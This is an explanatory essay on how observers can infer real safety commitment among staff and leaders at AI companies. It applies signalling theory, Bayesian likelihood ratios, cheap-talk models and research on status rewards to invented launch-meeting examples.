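# Displays of safety commitment inside AI companies and what they reveal

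## What counts as a display of safety commitment, and when does it tell you anything?

People at companies that develop advanced AI systems differ widely in how much they worry about the harm those systems might do. The possible harms range from misuse by criminals to systems that escape human control, and work to prevent them is usually called "safety". Employees and executives show their concern by raising it in meetings, signing open letters, joining safety teams, postponing launches, turning down money or resigning. A display of safety commitment (a display, for short) is any visible act or statement that an observer may read as a sign of concern for safety. Economists and psychologists have theories and experiments about how much such acts reveal, but the evidence from AI companies consists mostly of individual cases.

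For example, an engineer at an imaginary company might say in a launch meeting that she is worried about safety, because the team has had only four days to test a model due for release on Thursday. A colleague who has never worked with her would have to decide what to conclude from her remark.

He may have learned quite a lot about the model. He can check whether the team had four days, and the answer doesn't depend on why the engineer brought it up. He has learned much less about her. She may be ready to fight for a delay that would cost her a bonus, or she may work in a place where somebody voices worry at every launch meeting and managers like to hear it.

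### Committed, conforming, pretending

Here, a person is committed to safety if she would accept a real loss (of time, money, standing or a launch) when safety requires it. Most weeks, nothing tests this, so an engineer who would hold up a launch and one who wouldn't can do identical work for two years.

The economist Amartya Sen used the word "commitment" more narrowly in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". As the philosophers Peter and Schmid explain, he distinguished it from self-interest and sympathy. People act from sympathy when the suffering of others lowers their own welfare, and from commitment when their motive is independent of their own welfare, however broadly understood. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. If knowing about it makes you sick, you act from sympathy, but if you feel no worse off, think it wrong and are ready to stop it, you have a commitment.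 For Sen, an engineer who would delay a launch because she couldn't otherwise sleep acts from sympathy. She counts as committed on the looser definition here because she accepts the loss either way. Sen's view that observed choices cannot establish commitment without introspection and discussion also applies to the looser definition, since a vote to delay is equally consistent with a readiness to bear losses for safety and a fear of blame.

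Commitment also differs from the belief that AI is dangerous. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and make no sacrifice to reduce it, while a colleague who finds the talk of catastrophe overblown may still refuse to approve a model that failed its tests.

A person is conforming when she displays concern because others expect or reward it. Committed people do this too. She is deliberately pretending only if she knows that she would not accept the loss and wants others to think she would. Most conformity needs no such plan. The philosopher Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns against treating every signal as a strategic move, because questioning what a signal means then seems to accuse the sender of bad intentions. The colleague can doubt that the engineer's remark shows much about her without thinking she is a fraud.

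*Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) draws a finer division from social psychology, between three ways in which people accept influence. In compliance, they want a reward or approval. In identification, they want to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, such as membership of an admired group. In internalisation, the influence agrees with their own values. The division is useful to an observer because the behaviour should appear in different circumstances depending on which process produced it.

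Kelman tested this in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control rewards, another seemed attractive, another seemed credible, and the speaker in the control condition seemed none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one after being reminded of the speaker, and one with neither. Attitude change depended on surveillance among students who had heard the speaker who seemed to control rewards, on the reminder among those who had heard the attractive one, and on neither among those who had heard the credible one. The experiment was very different from a launch meeting, but it suggests that the colleague could watch whether the engineer's worry fades when her manager leaves the room,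 as it should if she is merely complying.

An engineer who talks about safety may care about it, enjoy the approval and exaggerate a little, all in the same sentence. Her beliefs can also change. The psychologist Greenwald asked subjects whether college education should be general or career-oriented, then led them to expect to write an essay for one side. Those who expected to argue against their own view accepted nearly equal numbers of arguments from both sides when they judged a standard set of statements. Opinions afterwards shifted towards the assigned position, although nobody had started writing the essay. So an engineer who first raises safety because her team expects it may come to believe what she says.

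Heavy pressure may be a poor way to change people's attitudes. In an earlier experiment by Kelman, seventh-grade students wrote essays about comic books after hearing a message that contradicted their initial views. Strong encouragement and an assured reward produced the most conformity in the essays, but attitudes changed most among students with more freedom to choose. Neither experiment shows that people become committed in the sense above, because both measured opinions, which the subjects could hold without giving anything up.

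### Four kinds of display

Some displays are statements, such as the engineer's remark, a pledge on a company website, or a name under a letter. Others are symbolic acts that show allegiance but require little sacrifice, such as going to the safety reading group or putting "safety" in the name of a team. Some acts require a larger personal sacrifice, as when an employee damages her standing by refusing to approve a release, or leaves and forfeits shares. Other displays are arrangements that bind future choices. A company might give outside testers a contractual right to publish what they find, or require the signature of someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

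The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI credible. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. CSET describes four mechanisms. "Tying hands" means making a public commitment. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, such as money spent on a testing facility, while installment costs are incurred later, such as those of continuing verification. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them over time depending on what it does.

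Under this scheme, a public promise can bind a company, but only if someone will penalize the company for breaking it. Otherwise it is just a statement. Similarly, an engineer commits herself more by saying "I will not approve this on Thursday", with her name in the minutes, than by saying "I'm worried".

People tend to give more weight to acts that require sacrifice than to words. Henrich (2007), in *Inferentially potent displays and their implications for cultural evolution*, suggests this tendency evolved because it protects people from manipulation when they learn from others. A sacrifice is evidence of commitment only if it would be harder on someone who isn't committed.

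A display doesn't have to be intended as one. Rosenstock counts any observable output as a possible signal, including what people leave unsaid, and points out that companies can't choose which of their actions others read for ethical content. A testing budget is a display to anyone who can see it, even if the finance department drew it up without an audience in mind.

### Observers and their decisions

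Rosenstock lists AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators among the audiences that may read the same signal differently. In the launch meeting, the colleague has to decide whether to voice his own doubts and whether the engineer would back him if he did. Her manager may be choosing someone to run the next release review. The company's leaders need to know whether staff would stand behind an expensive delay. A recruit who hears about the meeting wants to know whether the firm will let her do careful work.

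Outsiders must decide how far to trust a company's assurances, and they usually see displays of safety commitment second-hand. According to a US government-commissioned report described in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), workers at leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. Readers of the article learned of these concerns only through its description of the report, and a worker can have significant concerns without being willing to lose anything over them.

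These decisions need different amounts of confidence. If the manager thinks giving the review to an uncommitted person is four times as bad as passing over a committed one, she should appoint the engineer only when she is more than 80% confident that the engineer is committed. The colleague can act with much less confidence, because he risks only an awkward conversation if he has misjudged the engineer.

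### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind on evidence. In its odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, one starts with the odds of a hypothesis before the evidence and multiplies:

odds after the display = odds before the display × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which committed people make a given display divided by the rate at which uncommitted people make it. Doctors calculate the same ratio for a positive test result when they divide the test's true-positive rate by its false-positive rate. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the person is committed, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

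The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose 40% of the company's employees are committed, so the colleague starts with odds of 40 to 60, or two to three, that the engineer is committed. Suppose also that 90% of committed employees and 60% of uncommitted ones voice concern in launch meetings. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds by 1.5 gives odds of one to one, so the probability that the engineer is committed rises from 40% to 50%.

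Now suppose that she does something expensive, such as refusing in writing to approve the release, and that 50% of the committed and 5% of the uncommitted would do the same. The ratio is 10. The odds become 20 to 3, and the probability about 87%. That clears the manager's bar of 80%, which the spoken worry did not. The same sums for a company of 100 people look like this:

| What the employee does | Committed (of 40) | Uncommitted (of 60) | Chance that she is committed |
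|---|---|---|---|
| Voices concern | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Says nothing | 4 | 24 | about 14% |
| Makes the costly display | 20 | 3 | about 87% |
| Does not make it | 20 | 57 | about 26% |

A display's value as evidence depends on how much more often committed employees make it than uncommitted ones. The costly display can therefore be good evidence of commitment even though half of committed employees never make it. As Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) note in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, a sign can strongly support a hypothesis under which it is unlikely, provided it is even less likely under the alternative. Nearly every committed employee voices concern, but this is weak evidence because 60% of the others do too. If the company began to promote people for voicing concern, that 60% would rise and the ratio between the two groups' rates would fall towards 1.

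To judge whether someone's talk shows commitment, a colleague needs to know how likely an uncommitted person would be to talk the same way, as well as how likely a committed person would be. Psychologists have long suspected that people neglect the alternative explanation. In the standard experiment, participants learn how often a symptom occurs with one disease and may ask for one further figure. Most ask about a different symptom of the same disease, rather than the same symptom in the other disease, and earlier researchers took this as proof that people ignore the alternative. Crupi and colleagues disagree, arguing that the participants' choices largely match an optimal search for information and that the experiments leave open whether people judge evidence well or badly.

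Warmth adds no evidence of commitment unless uncommitted people find it hard to imitate. Frequency can mislead more. If the engineer voices worry in ten meetings and the colleague multiplies the odds that she is committed by 1.5 each time, he ends up about 97% sure of her. He has counted one piece of evidence ten times, because whatever leads an uncommitted person to speak up in the first meeting, whether habit or a watchful manager, will probably lead her to speak up in the other nine.

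The starting odds matter too. In a company where only 10% of staff are committed, the same costly display, with the same ratio of 10, raises the probability of commitment to about 53%.

Raising safety concerns is part of a safety team member's job, so one would expect the same words to reveal more when they come from the head of sales. *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* calls it a classic finding, from a 1961 experiment by Jones, Davis and Gergen, that behaviour outside a person's role is more informative about the person than behaviour within it. But *Role Performance and Person Perception*, by Colomy and Rhoades, reports an experiment in which the two were about equally informative. A role affects the ratio only by changing how often committed and uncommitted people speak. The ratio is 1 for a safety team in which everyone must file a list of concerns, but it may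 be considerably higher for a team whose members choose freely what to object to.

The absence of a display should be assessed in the same way. In the table, silence in the meeting lowers the probability from 40% to about 14%, a larger change than the increase from speaking up. That holds only if committed people seldom keep quiet, and some have reasons to. In a reply to *safety researchers should take public stance*, a researcher at an AI company declined to make the public statements that the post urged on lab employees, partly because they disagreed with the position itself. They added that speaking out would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company and reduce their influence there. An uncommitted person could give the same explanation. Suppose that such reasoning cut the share making the costly display to 20% of committed people and 2% of uncommitted people. The ratio would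 still be 10 and the display would still raise the probability to about 87%, but its absence would lower the probability only from 40% to about 35%.

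## Why can a costly act reveal what a statement cannot?

In the launch meeting example, we assumed that only 5% of uncommitted employees would refuse in writing to approve the release, which made a written refusal much better evidence of commitment than spoken worry. Economists would explain such a low figure by comparing what committed and uncommitted employees would each lose and gain by refusing.

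### Spence's job market

The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. She can see some things they can't change, such as age, and others they can, such as education. Spence called the changeable ones signals, and he counted time and psychological strain, as well as money, among the costs of acquiring them.

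His example has two groups of applicants. Each worker in the first group is worth 1 to the employer, and each worker in the second is worth 2. An amount y of education costs a worker in the first group y, but costs a worker in the second only y/2. Education doesn't make either group more productive.

Suppose the employer believes that workers with at least a certain amount of education, y*, are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Applicants will then get either no education or exactly y*, since any other amount would add cost without raising the wage. A less productive worker nets 1 without the education and 2 − y* with it, so he skips it if y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 1 without it and 2 − y*/2 with it, so he gets it if y* is below 2. If y* is 1.5, for instance, the less productive worker would net 0.5 with the education and the more productive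 one would net 1.25.

So for any requirement between 1 and 2 the groups sort themselves, and the recruits' performance confirms the employer's belief. Economists call this separating, because the two types act differently. When both types act alike, they are pooling, and the employer learns nothing. If education cost both groups the same, they would always pool. An applicant doesn't need to think of himself as signalling for this to work, because he only has to judge whether the wage is worth the trouble.

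### The same model in an AI lab

The engineer who might refuse in writing to approve a release would gain R from being believed to be committed, perhaps through her colleagues' trust or a place on the next release review. Before counting R, refusing leaves her 2 worse off if she is committed and 6 worse off if she is not. These numbers are invented, but such a difference could easily arise. Perhaps she would lose 6 in bonus and standing either way, but if she is committed, she would hate approving a model she thought unsafe, and avoiding that is worth 4 to her.

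A committed person who refuses gets R − 2, an uncommitted person who refuses gets R − 6, and anyone who approves the release gets 0. The committed person therefore refuses when R is above 2, and the uncommitted person approves when R is below 6. Their choices differ only when R is between 2 and 6.

| Value of being believed (R) | Committed person gains by refusing | Uncommitted person gains by refusing | Who refuses |
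|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5 | Neither |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | Only the committed person |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Both |

When R is 4, a refusal identifies a committed person with certainty because refusing costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone 10, committed and uncommitted people would make the same choice at any value of R, so refusing would reveal nothing about commitment, however painful it was. A display that cost the committed nothing and the uncommitted 5 would still separate them at R = 4. A costly signal is therefore a display that is informative because it costs the uncommitted more than the committed.

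In reality, the cost of refusing varies within each group. Suppose it is spread evenly between 0 and 4 among committed employees and between 3 and 9 among uncommitted ones, so that the averages are still 2 and 6. At R = 4, all of the committed employees refuse, as do the one-sixth of uncommitted employees whose cost is below 4, so the likelihood ratio is 6. If 40% of staff are committed, a refusal raises the probability that an employee is committed from 40% to 80%, the exact point at which the manager choosing someone to run the release review would be undecided.

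Signalling can also be wasteful. Spence pointed out that if his two groups are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone 1.5. Once education separates them, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones are left with less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off. The same can happen in the lab. If 60% of employees are committed and observers with no other information give everyone 60% of the trust, each employee gets 2.4 when R is 4. When refusals separate them, the committed employees end up with 2 and the others with nothing. The manager does gain, because she now knows whom to put in charge of the review.

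Spence's model fits an AI company badly in one respect. In the model, an employer eventually sees how productive her recruits are and corrects her beliefs. An employee's commitment to safety may go untested for years, so a manager who wrongly takes some act as a sign of it may never find out.

### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk, a statement that costs its sender nothing and binds the sender to nothing, can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. In the equilibrium they thought most useful to both sides, the reports are more informative when the two people's preferences are more similar.

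A manager might have two jobs to fill, one mostly testing models and the other mostly building products, with the same pay and prestige. He can learn a lot by asking a recruit which she would prefer, because they both want her in the right job. If the testing job came with a promotion, recruits who disliked testing would ask for it too.

A statement can lose its content gradually. Suppose a model needs between 0 and 12 more weeks of testing, with every length equally likely. An engineer knows the right number, and a manager sets the delay. If they want the same delay, the engineer can tell the manager the number and he can act on it. But if she always wants one week more than he does, she would add a week to any figure he took at face value, so he can't trust her figures exactly.

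The manager can still trust the engineer if her report is vaguer. If the model needs less than 4 weeks, she says "short" and he allows 2. If it needs more, she says "long" and he allows 8. At exactly 4 weeks she would like 5, which is equally far from 2 and 8. Below that she prefers 2 and above it she prefers 8, so she has no reason to mislead him. This calculation follows a version of the model in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides by the economist Wolitzky (2024), in which each side loses the square of the gap between the actual decision and the one it wanted. If the engineer wanted three weeks more than the manager, he couldn't rely even on "short" or "long", and would do just as well to ignore her.

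Wolitzky also describes the extreme case of a sender who wants the receiver to say yes whatever the truth is. The receiver learns nothing from her messages if sending them requires no sacrifice. Saying "I care about safety" requires none, so it is close to this case if everyone in the meeting wants to be thought committed, whether or not they are.

Statements that compare two things may be more credible. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so she can credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. An engineer who wants to look committed might likewise answer honestly if her manager asked which of two risks should get the remaining test time, because either answer makes her look equally concerned. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are,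 since a small preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. An engineer whose own project deals with one of the risks has a similar reason to favor that risk.

Many statements are neither free of consequences nor fully reliable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to claims that the listener can verify, where the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. The engineer's remark that the team had only four days to test the model is near the verifiable end, while her worry about it is much nearer to cheap talk.

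### Four ways for a display to cost something

The four mechanisms in CSET's scheme come from research on how states make threats believable. Political scientists had long studied two of them, sunk costs and tying hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) derived the other two by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. The examples in this table are invented.

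| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Staff example | Leadership example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only after backing down | An engineer tells the release committee in writing that she will leave it if it skips the outside test | A chief executive publishes a testing standard and agrees to lose his bonus if the company launches without meeting it |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens next | An engineer spends three weekends building a test that nobody asked for | A company pays outside testers a fee that it can't get back |
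| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | An engineer agrees to review every incident report for a year | A company sets aside a tenth of its computing power for safety tests each quarter |
| Reducible costs | Now, but the sender recovers some by following through | An engineer writes a full schedule for a delayed launch before the meeting | A company gives customers a discount in return for the right to postpone delivery |

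Tying hands takes nothing from a sincere sender, since a chief executive who really will meet the testing standard keeps his bonus. Sunk costs fall on everyone who makes the display, so they distinguish the committed from the uncommitted only if the committed mind them less or get something else out of them. The engineer who spent her weekends on a test may simply have wanted to know the result.

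Quek illustrates reducible costs with someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. The packing is wasted if they stay but saves work if they go. The engineer's schedule is likewise wasted if the launch goes ahead on Thursday but useful if the company postpones it. The customers' discount is similar, because it buys the company a right that is worth something only if the company is prepared to postpone. CSET also counts investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings are easier to examine, as a reducible cost. A company could recover part of that money by using the models, but would get little back if it ignored what it learned from them.

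Unlike sunk costs, installment costs have the weakness that the sender may stop incurring them. A company that sets aside a tenth of its computing power for safety work could quietly cut that to a twentieth. Quek notes that some signals of this kind need a further device to tie the sender's hands. The company might, for example, let an outside auditor publish the figure every quarter.

Most real displays combine several mechanisms. In Quek's example, when the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost.

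Quek also tested how credible people find each mechanism, in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 for a threat with no cost, 2.99 for one with a low cost and 4.27 for one with a high cost, and the drop from no cost to low cost was not statistically significant. Tying hands produced a similar pattern. With installment costs, even a high-cost threat was not significantly more credible than a no-cost one. A low cost made threats more credible only with reducible costs, where the average rating rose from 3.11 with no cost to 4.04 with a low cost and 4.95 with a high cost.

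If colleagues at an AI company think the same way, a small sacrifice may earn an employee no more credibility than a plain statement, unless it also makes her next step easier. But they may well not, since the participants were judging threats by unnamed countries. The ratings also measure only what participants believed, not whether they were right.

### Why sincere people may hold back

A threat is meant to convince others that the sender will fight, and a reassurance that the sender means no harm. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states find reassurance harder than threats. A signal is credible if it would be costly to a dishonest sender, even if it is not costly to an honest one. But the reassuring signals that political scientists have studied most, such as reducing forces, are usually costly to honest states too. A peaceful country that disarms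 becomes more vulnerable to other countries.

When a company delays a model to show that it takes safety seriously, its competitors can use the time whether or not the company is sincere. An employee who refuses to approve one release may have less influence over the next.

Honest senders may therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can copy. Suppose R = 1 in the lab example. Neither type will refuse to approve the release, because refusing costs even the committed person 2. But both types will make a milder display, such as asking for a safety item on the agenda, if it costs the committed 0.5 and the uncommitted 0.8. Since both types act the same way, an observer couldn't tell who is committed, and a person's failure to refuse wouldn't be evidence of insincerity.

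Tying hands ought to solve this problem, since honest senders lose nothing by it, but Yoder argues that audiences punish broken reassurances less reliably than broken threats. In the experiments he cites, the penalty for breaking an assurance was either weaker than for breaking a threat or absent. A company that promises to delay a launch faces a similar difficulty if its investors would welcome a broken promise.

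Changes in power make cooperation harder to interpret. In Yoder's account, a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it intends to do later, because stronger states could still hold it back. The same reasoning suggests that careful behaviour reveals less when an employee is on probation, or when a company still needs a regulator's goodwill, than it does once that pressure has gone.

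Yoder acknowledges that how often honest reassurance is costly is an empirical question, and his evidence concerns states. He also thinks reassurance remains possible. For an AI company, his argument mainly weakens the inference that the absence of a costly display shows a lack of commitment. That inference was already weak in the earlier example, where half of committed employees never made such a display.

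### When cost misleads

Spence's condition was that the cost of a signal must vary with the trait the observer wants to know about. At a company, the cost of a sacrifice also varies with wealth. Suppose refusing costs a rich committed employee 1 and a rich uncommitted one 3, while for colleagues with no savings the costs are 5 and 15. Within each group, the cost is three times as high for the uncommitted. But if the reward for refusing, R, is 4, both rich employees refuse and neither of the others does, so refusal reveals who has savings but not who is committed. An observer would have to compare people in similar circumstances, and even then could tell them apart only at a different R. The same problem applies to displays that involve giving up shares.

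Observers also have to guess at costs. Quek notes that credibility depends on the costs people perceive, whatever the real ones are. An engineer with an undisclosed job offer from another employer looks braver than she is. One whose manager quietly stops inviting her to meetings bears a cost that few colleagues will see. Companies' costs are even harder to guess. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries.

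Even when the cost is plain, observers may not use the information. In an earlier set of experimental games that Quek describes, players whom he had randomly given high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the payment was real evidence of resolve. But their opponents were equally likely to give in with or without it.

People seem to adjust how they interpret a message when they learn that it took less of the sender's own effort. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 399 participants read a message from a fictional friend, John. Some also saw a label saying that John had written parts of it with the help of AI. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write that way. The message's score was the warm-person rating divided by the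 sum of the two ratings, so 0.5 meant that the message didn't distinguish warm people from cold ones. An apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, the likelihood ratio was 3 without the label and 1 with it.

The second experiment suggested that participants saw the label as weakening the evidence, not as a sign of bad character. The label lowered John's warmth ratings when he apologised or gave thanks, but made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed someone else. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, the most common explanation was that he needed help finding the words. The studies concerned warmth between friends in imaginary situations, so they don't establish how colleagues would judge a safety memo. But they fit Spence's reasoning, in which time is one of the costs of a signal. With an AI system, an uncommitted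 employee can now produce in a minute the kind of thoughtful memo about risk that once took an evening to write.

Finally, an act can distinguish people by a trait other than commitment. Spence observed that education may be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because how hard it is to get may depend on one kind of ability and not another. Refusing to approve a release is easy for a committed person who would have hated approving it, but also for a stubborn person who enjoys a fight. If stubborn people are common among those who refuse, the manager may be choosing a difficult colleague to run the review.

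A refusal can also come from an unusual belief about the risk. Suppose two engineers would each lose 6 units by refusing to approve a launch, and both regard a disaster as 100 units bad. One puts the chance of disaster at 10%, so the expected harm is 10 and she refuses. The other puts it at 2%, so the expected harm is 2 and he approves. They are equally willing to bear losses for safety and disagree only about how risky the model is. A manager who concluded that only she was committed to safety would be wrong, and would overlook a disagreement that more testing might settle.

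It is often just as unclear which concern led a company to accept a cost. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic had concluded that a broad release would be irresponsible because the model could carry out cyberattacks, and it gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare. Forgoing general sales looks expensive. Concern about cyberattacks or fear of being blamed for one would explain the decision, and an outsider who saw only the decision could not tell how much each had mattered. Yoder describes the same difficulty between states, where one government may see what another has done without knowing which interest the action served.

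## What happens to the signal when concern for safety earns status?

When the reward for refusing to approve a release rose from 4 to 7, uncommitted employees began to refuse too. Inside a company, much of this reward would be a status reward, meaning the esteem, promotion, access or influence people gain when others see them as concerned about safety.

In another example with invented numbers, 40 of a company's 100 employees are committed to safety, and some employees write a critical memo before each launch. The burden of writing one is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 5 for a committed employee, and anywhere from 3 to 8 for an uncommitted one. Each employee writes a memo if the reward, R, is greater than her burden. At R = 3, for example, 60% of committed employees write one and none of the others do.

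| Reward (R) | Committed authors (of 40) | Uncommitted authors (of 60) | Chance that an author is committed | Chance that a non-author is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 0 | 100% | about 21% |
| 4 | 32 | 12 | about 73% | about 14% |
| 5 | 40 | 24 | 62.5% | 0% |
| 7 | 40 | 48 | about 45% | 0% |
| 8 | 40 | 60 | 40% | (everyone writes) |

As the reward R rises, writing a memo becomes weaker evidence of commitment, and not writing one becomes stronger evidence against it. At R = 3, a memo proves that its author is committed. At R = 4, a memo is no longer enough for the manager who wants to be more than 80% sure of someone's commitment before appointing them to run the release review. At R = 7, a memo raises the chance of commitment only from 40% to 45%, but failing to write one proves that an employee is not committed.

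By then the display carries little information, because only 12 people omit it. Suppose the manager labels each employee committed or uncommitted, whichever is more likely. She gets 16 people wrong at R = 3, 20 at R = 4 and 24 at R = 5. At R = 7 she gets 40 wrong, which is no better than she would do without the memos. She would do even worse if she had learned to trust memos when R was 3 and hadn't noticed that a new promotion policy had raised it to 7. She would then trust 88 memo writers, 48 of whom would be uncommitted.

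### Esteem depends on who else takes part

The example holds R fixed, but the esteem that a memo earns depends on what observers infer from it, which depends on who else writes one. Suppose that being seen as certainly committed is worth 8 more than being seen as certainly uncommitted, and that partial confidence is worth a proportionate amount. If R is 5, observers think an author is 62.5% likely to be committed and a non-author is certain not to be. Writing a memo is then worth 62.5% of 8, which is 5, so the assumed R is consistent with what observers infer. For R to be 7, the 8 would have to rise to about 15.4, because when 88 people write memos, each memo does less for its author's reputation.

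*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) divides this reputational gain into honour and stigma. Honour is how far above average participants appear, and stigma is how far below average abstainers appear. At R = 3, writing a memo adds 60 percentage points to the probability observers assign to an employee being committed, and not writing one subtracts 19. At R = 7 the figures are about 5 and 40, so people write mostly to avoid looking uncommitted.

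Excuses reduce the stigma of not writing a memo but don't change the honour of writing one. If a tenth of each group never hears about the launch in time to write, the chance that a non-author is committed at R = 7 rises from zero to about 19%, while the chance for an author stays at 45%. Compulsion reduces the honour instead. If a tenth of each group must write memos as part of the job, and observers can't tell who they are, the chance that an author is committed at R = 3 falls from 100% to about 81%, while the chance for a non-author stays at 21%.

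Sometimes the same people could settle into either of two norms. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's examples, people's concern for a cause varies from 0 to 1, and high values are more common than low ones, so the average is two thirds. Suppose that appearing one unit more concerned is worth 9 to everyone, and that taking part requires a sacrifice of 5. If everybody takes part, a lone abstainer would look like someone with no concern at all, two thirds of a unit below average. She would lose 6, so even people who don't care take part. If nobody takes part, the first person to do so would look as concerned as anyone can be, but that is only a third of a unit above average, a gain of 3. Even the most concerned person, who gets another 1 from helping the cause, would gain only 4 in total and so would not take part.

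Two AI companies with identical staff could therefore differ completely in how often people voice concern, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that one had hired more committed people. According to the model, such a difference is most likely when only a few people care very little about safety and everyone is anxious not to be mistaken for one of them.

### Why rewards obscure motives

Bénabou and Tirole assume that people do good for a mixture of reasons. They care about the cause, want whatever material reward is on offer, and want others to think well of them (or want to think well of themselves). An observer sees only what the mixture produces. When someone does more than expected, the observer has to decide how much of her extra motivation to put down to caring about the cause. In the simplest version of the model, where caring about the cause and wanting the reward are unrelated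 and everyone is equally concerned about reputation, that share is:

share = 1 / (1 + y²θ²)

Here y is the size of the reward, and θ measures how much people differ in wanting it, relative to how much they differ in caring about the cause. If people differ equally in both, θ is 1. The observer then attributes all of the extra motivation to caring about the cause when there is no reward, half of it when the reward is 1, a fifth when it is 2, and a tenth when it is 3. The decline is slower if people who care more about the cause tend to care less about the reward.

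Rewards can even reduce the amount of good people do, because they can spoil the reputation that some people took part to earn. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. When offered about $7, 30% of women and 37% of men agreed, though the increase among men was not statistically significant. When people could give the money to charity, 53% of women and 33% of men agreed. The model fits these results if women care more than men about appearing compassionate, but the experiment didn't measure that.

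In the model, if people vary much more in their desire for money than in their motivation for the task, the risk of such a fall is greatest around the point where the reward covers the value of their time. Taking part suggests that someone is not greedy when the reward is below that point, and that she is greedy when it is above. An engineer who gives up her weekends to review incident reports may look devoted while the work is unpaid, but less so once it comes with a bonus worth more to her than the weekends.

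An experiment at Princeton University tested the interaction between payment and reputation more directly. Its 161 undergraduates could earn money for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys, X and then Z, for up to five minutes. Chance determined whether a student worked for the American Red Cross or the National Rifle Association (NRA), and whether she also earned the same amount for herself. It also determined whether her effort stayed private or she had to tell the other participants afterwards which charity she had worked for and how much she had earned for it and for herself. For the Red Cross, which 92% of Princeton undergraduates viewed favourably in a survey, the average numbers of completed pairs were:

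| | No payment to the student | Payment to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 517 | 737 |
| Public | 900 | 814 |

Unpaid students put in about three quarters more effort in front of an audience than in private. Payment raised effort in private but made no statistically significant difference in public, as one would expect if it made hard work less impressive to the audience. In a separate check, the experimenters found that the students had not simply reached their maximum typing speed. The students also weren't just showing off their typing, because an audience made no significant difference to unpaid effort when they worked for a cause they thought their peers disliked.

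The experiment measured effort, not what observers concluded about anyone, so it supports the theory only indirectly. Each of the eight combinations of conditions had only about 20 students. Pressing keys for five minutes is also very different from delaying the launch of an AI model.

Praise has limits similar to those of money. If people differ in how much they want esteem, publicity makes observers suspect that good deeds are bids for it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, once publicity is already high, making behaviour eight times as visible only doubles the reputational push to do good, because the weight observers give to each deed falls to about a quarter. Bénabou and Tirole add that anonymous donations are widely considered the most admirable kind, yet typically make up less than 1% of donations. If an employee does careful work and declines an award for it, colleagues who hear that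 she declined may suspect her of seeking esteem too.

### What a leadership can learn from its staff

An observer may care more about what the whole staff thinks than about any one employee. The leaders of an AI company might count the warnings engineers file about a model and treat the total as evidence of how risky the model is. They might also praise the people who file warnings, to encourage more warnings.

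*Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) models this conflict. Each person contributes to a public good according to her motivation, her private information about how valuable the good is, and her desire for esteem. A leader decides how visible the contributions will be, observes the average, and then makes her own decision. Greater visibility raises the average but makes it harder to interpret, because the leader doesn't know exactly how strongly people are responding to being seen.

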